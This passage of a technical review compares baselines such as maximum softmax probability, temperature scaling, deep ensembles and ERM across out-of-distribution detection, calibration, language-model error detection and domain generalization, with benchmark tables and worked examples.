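They also built two small datasets of points on a plane to show that neither approach is always better. In the first, the two familiar classes are clusters side by side, and the unfamiliar points lie well beyond the second cluster. A linear classifier becomes more confident the further a point is from the boundary between its classes, so it gives the unfamiliar points the highest confidence. MSP gets an AUROC of 0, and the distance to the nearest training point gets 100. In the second, the unfamiliar points sit close to the boundary, next to a few stray familiar ones. MSP gets 100, and the distance to the nearest training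 point gets 32.5. This example is weaker evidence against distance methods in general, because averaging the distance to all the training points in each class, and then taking the nearest class, also gets 100.

Another way to improve MSP is to train a better classifier. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) studied the case where unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, for example by training on 20 classes of TinyImageNet and testing on 180 others. Researchers in that field usually reported beating MSP by a wide margin. Vaze and colleagues trained the ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied distortions of its training images and a few other standard tricks. They made the same changes when training ARPL+CS, a leading specialised method that trains on artificial stand-ins for unfamiliar classes.

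| Method | CIFAR-10, 4 new classes | TinyImageNet, 180 new classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP as published | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| ARPL+CS as published | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| MSP, better training | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| Max logit, better training | 93.6 | 83.0 |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 93.9 | 82.5 |

The published gap of about 20 points on TinyImageNet therefore came from a difference in training. Over six benchmarks, max logit and the retrained ARPL+CS differed by 0.03 points on average. This test is fairer than many because Vaze and colleagues improved the rival method as well. MSP was still about 1.7 points behind both, so part of the baseline's improvement came from switching to logits. Another rival, OpenHybrid, had a published score of 95.0 on the CIFAR-10 test, higher than all of these. Vaze and colleagues could not match its published results with their shorter training.

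Across the benchmarks, a classifier's accuracy on its own classes had a correlation of 0.95 with its AUROC on new ones. One proposed explanation is that more accurate classifiers are also better calibrated, so their low confidence is a better sign of an unfamiliar input. The correlation was weaker among very different networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, at 0.88 when the new classes resembled the old ones and 0.63 when they didn't.

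The broadest comparison, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), covers about 40 methods. Zhang and colleagues tuned each method on unfamiliar images from categories that do not appear in the test. They also dropped some popular test images with obvious resizing artefacts, which make detection trivially easy. Tajwar and colleagues had used such images in six of their 16 pairs, and ODIN's two largest gains without tuning were on those pairs.

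The benchmark separates "near" unfamiliar images, which resemble the training data, from "far" ones. The table shows AUROC for some of the methods that work on an already trained classifier. ASH, the newest, prunes the network's internal activations before computing a score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
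| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Max logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On far images at ImageNet scale, most of these methods beat MSP, and ASH does so by more than ten points. But ASH is the worst method in the table on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no single winner. On near images, MSP is hard to beat. It scored 83.3 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and of the 19 other methods that leave the classifier's training unchanged, only temperature scaling, a simple calibration method, did better, with 83.7.

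Methods that train on a separate collection of unfamiliar images can also outperform MSP. One of them, outlier exposure, raised the AUROC on near images from 80.3 to 88.3 for CIFAR-100. On the ImageNet subset, it gained only 1.5 points on near images and did slightly worse than MSP on far ones. *AOE* (2026), which also trains with outliers, still uses MSP to make the final decision.

### Detecting mistakes instead of unfamiliar images

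All of these tests check whether a detector can spot unfamiliar inputs, but users mostly care whether the classifier's answer is wrong. A classifier might correctly label a slightly blurred photo of a dog and mislabel an ordinary one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) objects that the usual tests reward a detector for accepting familiar images that the classifier mislabels.

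They propose a different measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It ranks predictions by confidence and averages the error rates of the top one, the top two, and so on. Suppose a classifier gets three out of four images right. If its mistake has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If the mistake ranks third, they are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15. Lower is better, and a more accurate classifier also gets a better score. An earlier method, ConfidNet, had ranked mistakes better than a softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did worse on this measure because the baseline, which averages 50 randomised runs of the network, had a more accurate classifier.

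The table shows their results, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer (a large pretrained image network) that classifies CIFAR-100 photos.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photos | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted photos | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
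| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The distance method helps with some new classes and is worse for everything else. Jaeger and colleagues found this pattern across their six datasets, where softmax scores, sometimes averaged over several runs, were best or close to best except on images from new classes. *VOLTA* (2026) cites another study that similarly found that many methods that improve on MSP for unfamiliar inputs are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. So MSP remains a strong choice for catching ordinary errors, corrupted photos or new varieties of known classes.

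Jaeger and colleagues also found that a rounding error had been hurting MSP's results. Very confident predictions have probabilities so close to 1 that standard 32-bit numbers round them to exactly 1, which erases the ranking among them. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of predictions. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting mistakes from 85.9 to 94.9, a larger gain than many new methods have claimed over MSP. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the problem may affect any comparison that uses MSP with this kind of network.

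### Recent use, and errors in language models

MSP is still a standard comparison in 2026. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) uses it as the reference point for classifying plant diseases, and *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) includes it among the baselines for models that make predictions from tables of data. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), detection methods of all these kinds, including MSP's successors, do worse when the training data comes from a single domain, such as medical imaging, than when it comes from the varied photo collections researchers normally use.

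The same idea now serves as a baseline for catching errors in large language models. These models write one token at a time, each with a softmax probability, so researchers have to combine the probabilities to score a whole answer. *HD-NDEs* (2025) describes two common scores, the maximum and the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens in a sentence, where a higher value means more doubt. Suppose one four-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and another has 0.6 throughout. The maximum is higher for the first answer (1.61 versus 0.51), but the average is higher for the second (0.51 versus 0.48). A fluent sentence with a single wrong date resembles the first answer, so averaging can hide the error.

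Another option is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that summing entropy over the whole answer makes longer answers look more uncertain, so its comparison also includes a per-token average.

A more basic problem is that token probabilities also reflect wording. A model may be confident in a fact but spread probability over several ways of phrasing it. Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and measuring the spread over the groups. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this takes more compute because it always requires several answers. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) tries to avoid part of that computation by estimating uncertainty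 from the probabilities of the generated answers, without a second model to compare their meanings.

The closest relative of MSP is the score in *The First Token Knows* (2026), which looks only at the first token that carries content, skipping spaces and prefixes like "Answer:". It takes the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

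where $H$ is their entropy. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. An even split between two tokens gives 0.85. The model has to write only one answer, while the sampling methods in the same comparison need ten more for every question.

None of these scores can catch an error that the model makes with full confidence. *TDGNet* (2026) gives this as the main weakness of token entropy. Tajwar and colleagues built the same weakness into their first set of points, where the classifier was most confident about the inputs it had never seen.

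## Deep ensembles and temperature scaling for model uncertainty

A detector for unfamiliar inputs works as long as they get lower confidence than familiar ones, even if all the probabilities are too high. Other uses need accurate probabilities. If a hospital sends a model's diagnoses to a doctor whenever the confidence is below 90%, it relies on the remaining diagnoses being right at least nine times in ten. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right.

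In the mid-2010s, most research on model uncertainty used Bayesian neural networks, which are hard to build and slow to train. Two much simpler methods appeared in 2016 and 2017. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by a single number, and deep ensembles train the same network several times and average the results.

### Measuring calibration

Let $\hat{Y}$ be the class a model predicts, $\hat{P}$ its confidence in that class and $Y$ the true class. Perfect calibration means that

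$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1].$$

So 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite dataset, because hardly any two predictions have the same confidence. Researchers instead sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

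Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, which we sort into two bins. The upper bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. The lower bin has 40 with an average confidence of 65%, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points.

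A useless predictor can get a perfect ECE. With ten equally common classes, a program that always gives each class a probability of 10% is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) add in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that ECE is a biased estimate of the true calibration error, and that the bias can differ between models. A refined version of ECE that they tested ranked methods differently depending on the number of bins.

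Most papers therefore also report the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$ over the test set, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct class. The loss on an example is 0.06 if the model gives the correct class 94% and 4.6 if it gives it 1%, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A model gets its best expected score only by predicting the true probabilities, and the constant predictor scores badly.

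### Dividing by one number

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but often much more overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a 5-layer network of a 1998 design. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log-likelihood got worse.

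Their remedy, temperature scaling, is a one-parameter version of a 1999 technique called Platt scaling. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before applying softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \text{softmax}(z / T)_k$$

In the earlier example, logits of 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse gave "dog" a probability of 0.94. With $T = 2$, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. If about 74% of the photos with these logits really show dogs, the new confidence is accurate.

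To choose $T$, a user freezes the trained network and searches for the value that gives the best log-likelihood on validation data. This takes a fraction of a second. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the largest one stays the largest. The predicted class therefore never changes, and neither does the accuracy. (The temperature setting in chatbots does the same division, but there it controls how random the text is.)

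Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible corrections. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class. Matrix scaling lets each adjusted logit depend on all the original logits. Histogram binning groups predictions by confidence and replaces the confidence in each group with that group's accuracy on validation data. The table shows some of their ECE results in percent.

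| Data | No correction | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer network | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer network | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | failed | 4.36 |
| Photos of cars | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 |
| Newsgroup posts | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 |
| Reuters news articles | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

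With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit, and it overfitted badly on CIFAR-100's 5,000 validation images. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so despite its extra parameters it was nearly equivalent to temperature scaling.

Guo and colleagues write that temperature scaling outperformed all the other methods on images. In their table, it had the lowest ECE in only 10 of 15 image tests. In the other five it trailed the best method by 0.6 points or less, which hardly matters compared with the original errors.

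Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it can't correct every kind of error. In a two-class problem with a single logit, such as spam detection, a logit of 0 means a probability of 50% at any temperature. If 70% of messages with a logit of 0 are spam, no value of $T$ will correct the error. Platt scaling can correct it because it also adds a fitted constant to the logit, but this may change some predicted classes. With two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged, so it doesn't help decide which medical cases to send to a doctor first.

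### Averaging several networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, while an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. It makes predictions by averaging over that distribution. Computing this average exactly is infeasible, so researchers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular approximation, switches off random parts of a network at prediction time and averages the outputs of several passes.

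Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed something plainer. Train $M$ copies of the same network, each from different random starting weights and with the training examples in a different random order, and then average their probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x)$$

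"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" recommends an ensemble of $M = 5$ networks. If two networks see a photo of a truck, and one gives 90% to dog and 10% to horse while the other gives 10% to dog and 90% to horse, the average is 50% for each. Either network alone would have been confidently wrong, but the average shows that the ensemble is uncertain.

Researchers had long used ensembles to improve accuracy, often training each model on a different random sample of the data. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that sampling this way made results worse. They also tried training on inputs slightly altered to mislead the network. This helped on handwritten digits, but on photos of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

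The deep ensembles paper's main comparison with Bayesian methods tested an ensemble of five networks against Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), another Bayesian approximation. It used ten regression datasets, where the model predicts a number and an error bar. The table shows four of them. Lower is better for both measures, and the root mean squared error ignores the error bars.

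| Dataset | Log-likelihood score: PBP | Dropout | Ensemble | Squared-error score: PBP | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Yacht | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Protein | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 4.73 | 4.36 | 4.71 |
| Concrete | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 5.67 | 5.23 | 6.03 |

The ensemble had the best log-likelihood on eight of the ten datasets, although two of those leads were well within the margin of error. It had the lowest squared error on only two. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the weaker squared-error results to their training objective, which measures the quality of the error bars as well as the predictions. They copied the competing methods' scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

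"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" tested only ensembles on ImageNet, because the other methods would have taken too much compute. The error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then 0.789. On both measures, five networks gave almost 90% of the improvement over one network that ten gave.

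### When the data change

Guo and colleagues had assumed that validation and test data come from the same source. This assumption often fails in use, for example when a camera gets dirty or a website's visitors change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how well the methods work when the data change in this way. For images, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. For a dataset of online advertisements, where the model predicts clicks, they replaced some input categories with random ones. They tuned every method automatically, except on ImageNet, and used ensembles of ten.

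The table shows ECE in percent. The median is the ECE on a typical distorted test set, and a quarter of the sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Adverts, median | Adverts, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
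| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

Temperature scaling still helps on distorted images, but much less than on clean ones. The fitted $T$ corrects for how overconfident the network was on clean validation images. If blur lowers accuracy while the logits stay large, the same $T$ is too small. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse.

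Ensembles did best on images, and their lead was largest under strong distortion. On advertisements, their ECE was slightly worse than an ordinary network's, but they ranked the advertisements better at most levels of shift and had a better Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that ensembles perform best on most metrics, which is fair as long as ECE is not treated as the only metric.

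They also found that small tests could mislead. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a Bayesian method called variational inference beat all the others. But it was hard to get working on ImageNet, and on the advertisements it performed so poorly that they left it out of the main plots.

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 kinds of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 kinds not seen in training. Even with the ensemble, the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

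### Counting in ensemble members

Ashukha and colleagues studied how much the more elaborate averaging methods gain on ordinary rather than shifted test data. They noticed that many comparisons were unfair because log-likelihood depends on temperature, so a method could score well only because its default temperature happened to suit the test set. On ImageNet, for example, giving each ensemble member a differently cropped copy of the image lowered the log-likelihood without temperature scaling but raised it with scaling.

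They therefore compared methods by their log-likelihood at each method's best temperature, which they called the calibrated log-likelihood (CLL). To avoid fitting and testing on the same images, they split the test set in half, fitted $T$ on one half, scored the method on the other, and averaged over five random splits. Adjusting the temperature was enough to remove some published differences. On three of the four network designs they tried on CIFAR, ordinary single networks mostly matched Monte Carlo dropout and two other Bayesian approximations.

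A difference in log-likelihood is hard to interpret, so they converted it into a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of a method $m$ that averages $k$ predictions is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

$$\text{DEE}_m(k) = \min \{ \, l \ge 1 : \text{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_m(k) \, \}$$

The measure interpolates between whole numbers of networks, so a method can be worth 1.4 networks. Measuring this took 128 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset on CIFAR. The table shows how many networks 100 averaged predictions are worth under each method.

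| Method | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 4.1 | 28.2 |
| Snapshot ensembles | 33.8 | 100.0 | 26.8 |

On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, running dropout 100 times performed as well as a deep ensemble of 1.1 networks, the same result as one ordinary network run once. SWAG, which samples weights from the region where training ended, matched an ensemble of three to six networks. Two other methods did better by repeatedly raising the learning rate during training, which pushes the network towards a different solution each time, and saving copies along the way. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that finding several distinct solutions matters most, which independent training does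 automatically.

The score of 100 for snapshot ensembles on WideResNet is suspicious. Ashukha and colleagues think the networks in their deep ensemble may have needed longer training in this case, so the baseline used for the score was probably too weak.

They also found a baseline that needs even less compute, test-time augmentation, which averages one network's predictions over several randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, ten copies improved a single network's negative calibrated log-likelihood from 0.223 to 0.174. Variational inference with ten samples and no augmentation scored 0.184, and a deep ensemble of ten scored 0.148. On ImageNet, a single network with augmentation came close to a plain deep ensemble that averaged the same number of predictions.

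### The cost, and whether one larger network would do

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, and five times the storage. The networks can train in parallel, but every prediction still requires running all five. Monte Carlo dropout also needs many passes per prediction, though it stores only one network. Ashukha and colleagues found that methods which save copies during one long training run could match deep ensembles on CIFAR with two to five times less training, but they needed to average more copies, so predictions took up to 25 times more compute.

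Someone with that budget could instead train one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that this would bring the same benefits. They start by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. If $U(p) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability, then

$$U(\text{average prediction}) = \text{variance between members} + \text{average } U \text{ of the members}.$$

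In the truck example, each network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so each has $U = 0.18$. The average prediction has $U = 0.5$, and the additional 0.32 comes from disagreement between the networks. The usual explanation for the success of ensembles is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar data, and that a single network cannot reproduce this disagreement.

Abe and colleagues confirmed that ensemble members disagree more on shifted images, but the extra disagreement nearly vanished when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. Disagreement therefore rises because each network is less certain, and it adds little information about the shift. An ensemble of four 18-layer networks also performed almost identically to one wider network on CIFAR-10, and the two improved on the same images. Across many designs, an ensemble's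 performance on ordinary data predicted its performance on shifted data, as it does for single networks.

Ovadia and colleagues had earlier tried a similar control and got a different result. They doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network, and it did no better under medium or strong distortion. Doubling the filters multiplies the weights by about four, so the wider network was still much smaller than an ensemble of ten. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single models of similar accuracy, which is a fairer test of whether ensembles have a special advantage. Their comparison doesn't show how large a network to train, and Abe and colleagues agree that ensembles are a convenient way to improve on existing models.

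They also assume that a larger network has sensible probabilities, but Guo and colleagues found that ECE grew with depth and width. Later work suggests that this was specific to the networks of the time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general trend toward worse calibration in newer or more accurate image models. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not rely on convolutions, were among the best calibrated on both ordinary and shifted images. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences between model families. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares these findings with earlier ones and concludes that researchers have not reached agreement.

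Temperature scaling remains the usual first step in calibrating language models that classify text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to encoder-based models, calls it the simplest and most effective correction after training. It credits Guo and colleagues with showing that modern networks, including transformers, can become overconfident. Their experiments included no transformers, though, and the later results for vision transformers point the other way. Users of a text classifier should therefore measure its ECE on their own held-out texts before assuming that it is overconfident. Fitting $T$ on the same texts takes almost no compute, and a value close to 1 would mean the model needed little correction.

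## Ordinary training as a baseline for domain generalization and continual learning

Researchers in domain generalization want models that work on kinds of data they never trained on, and researchers in continual learning want models that keep learning from a stream of data without losing what they learned earlier. Both areas start from the view that ordinary training is the problem. In 2020, one paper in each area compared the specialised methods with something close to ordinary training, which did about as well or better in most tests.

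### Training on several domains, testing on another

In domain generalization, researchers train a classifier on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a domain they held back. PACS, a standard dataset, has 9,991 images of seven classes, such as dogs and horses, in four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A researcher might train on the first three and test on sketches. Daumé's copied features need some labelled data from the target domain, and CORAL needs unlabelled data from it. Domain generalization methods have no data from the target domain, so they all rely on the assumption that some pattern in the training domains will also hold in the new one.

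The baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the training examples and trains a model to minimize its average loss on them. ERM ignores the domain labels, which the specialised methods use in different ways. Deep CORAL aligns the features of the training domains with each other. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors, and Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains.

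Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, objected that researchers had tested these methods on different datasets and networks, and that some had not explained how they chose their settings. They built a testbed called DomainBed with 14 algorithms, including ERM, and seven image datasets. Two are altered versions of MNIST digits. The largest, DomainNet, has 586,575 images in six domains.

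*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* tried 20 random combinations of settings for every algorithm and every held-out domain. It repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 models. The first version of the paper, in 2020, had covered nine algorithms with 45,900 models.

On four datasets with published results, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM averaged 81.9% accuracy. The best published competing results, chosen separately for each dataset, averaged 81.6%. On PACS, ERM scored 85.5%, below the published 87.8% for a newer method called RSC, but RSC scored 85.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it themselves.

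Part of ERM's strength came from using a larger network. Most earlier work on PACS had used an 18-layer network, while DomainBed used a 50-layer one. That change alone raised ERM's average over the seven datasets from 62.8% to 66.6%, more than any of the 13 other algorithms gained over ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede that their result doesn't refute earlier work, since some competing methods might also improve with a stronger implementation.

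### How the selection rule decides the result

A search over 20 combinations of settings produces 20 models, and somebody has to pick one. Ordinary tuning relies on held-out data from the same source as the test data, which researchers in domain generalization don't have, so they need another rule. DomainBed includes three. With sketches as the test domain, they work like this:

- **Training-domain validation.** Pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out photos, paintings and cartoons. This assumes that sketches resemble the training images.
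- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** Train three models with each combination of settings, leaving out photos, then paintings, then cartoons, and measure each model on the style it missed. Pick the settings with the best average and retrain on all three styles. This assumes that sketches differ from the training styles about as much as those styles differ from each other.
- **Oracle.** Pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, because it uses the test domain. They include it to show how much a better rule could gain.

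The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Average, training-domain | Average, leave-one-out | Average, oracle | Colored MNIST, training-domain | Colored MNIST, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 51.5 | 58.6 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 52.0 | 67.7 |
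| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 52.1 | 61.1 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |

The selection rule matters so much on Colored MNIST because a digit's colour helps to predict its label, but the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Suppose one IRM run relies on colour and scores 85% on held-out training images but 50% on the test domain, while another relies on shape and scores 72% on both. Training-domain validation selects the first run, so the reported score is 50%. The oracle selects the second, so the reported score is 72%, even though the algorithm and the 20 runs are the same. In the real results, IRM leads ERM by half a point under training-domain validation and by ten points under the oracle.

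*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* claims that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of its model-selection rules. Its own results contradict this: CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, but with only three repetitions of each result, a real one-point advantage could easily go undetected. Their advice to use either ERM or CORAL is a fairer reading of the table than "nothing beats ERM".

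Ties with ERM are also not very surprising. Most of the specialised methods add a penalty to ERM's objective and become ERM as the penalty's weight approaches zero, so a well-tuned version should rarely do much worse. When a method does, a failed run is a likely cause. For example, MMD, which like CORAL matches features across domains, scored 23.4% on DomainNet with a standard error of 9.5 points. In the 2020 version of the same study, it scored 39.4% on DomainNet and averaged 66.8% across datasets, only 0.2 points behind ERM.

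*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that DomainBed's protocol may have lowered the scores of many existing methods. In its experiments, models with high accuracy on training-domain validation data often did badly on the test domain, because the training and validation data contained the same misleading correlations. This may partly explain RSC's lower score in DomainBed, but RSC's score on PACS rose only to 86.2% under DomainBed's oracle. Either the published run had freer access to the test domain than that oracle allows, or it differed in some other way.

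Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its settings. That seems right, because having one good model among 20 doesn't help a user who doesn't know which one to deploy.

### Methods that later beat ERM

Within a year, *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) reported a clear improvement over ERM on DomainBed's five datasets of natural and drawn images. The method averages the network's weights over many training steps, starting when the validation loss stops falling and ending when it has clearly begun to rise.

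The justification involves flat minima. Training looks for weights with a low loss, and in some places the loss stays low if the weights change slightly, while in others it rises steeply. Cha and colleagues measure this with the worst loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights $\theta$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}^{\gamma}(\theta) = \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \gamma} \hat{\mathcal{E}}(\theta + \Delta)$$

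A new domain changes the loss at every point. Weights in the middle of a wide, flat region are more likely to keep a low loss after the change than weights at its edge, and Cha and colleagues found that ERM tended to stop at the edge. They also prove that the loss on a new domain is at most the worst loss within distance $\gamma$ of the weights plus two other terms, one of which measures how different the domains are. They note that the bound becomes uninformative as $\gamma$ approaches zero, so it supports the idea more than it explains the size of the gain.

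| Method, 50-layer network | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|
| ERM, DomainBed's training length | 63.3 |
| ERM, three times as long on DomainNet | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 64.5 |
| SWAD | 66.9 |
| CORAL with SWAD | 67.3 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 68.1 |
| ERM++ without the validation images | 67.7 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 |
| MIRO with ERM++ | 69.4 |

Cha and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points for SWAD over ERM. However, they found that DomainBed's 5,000 training steps were too few for DomainNet and used 15,000 for SWAD. ERM also improves with longer training, which reduces the gain to 2.7 points, still larger than that of any algorithm in DomainBed.

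SWAD makes little use of the domain labels, so its success doesn't support the idea behind most of the earlier methods, that a model generalizes better if it learns what the domains have in common. Adding CORAL, which does use the labels, improved the result by 0.4 points. SWAD also does more than raise accuracy on the training domains, which doesn't guarantee better accuracy on unseen ones. On PACS, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy on the training domains from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on unseen domains from 85.3% to 83.8%.

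*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) kept ERM's objective and tuned things that DomainBed had left fixed. It starts from better pretrained weights, trains until validation accuracy stops improving, and then retrains on the training and validation images together. It also averages the weights during training. For the first few hundred steps, it trains only the new final layer, so that the early, noisy updates don't damage the pretrained features.

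ERM++ scored 68.9%, which is 4.7 points above ERM and 0.8 above the best earlier method in the comparison, a combination of SWAD and MIRO. MIRO keeps a network's features close to the pretrained ones. Without the retraining on validation images, ERM++ scored 67.7%, slightly below that combination. Its lead over earlier methods therefore depends on one step that those methods could also have used. Adding MIRO improves ERM++ by half a point, compared with 1.7 points for ERM.

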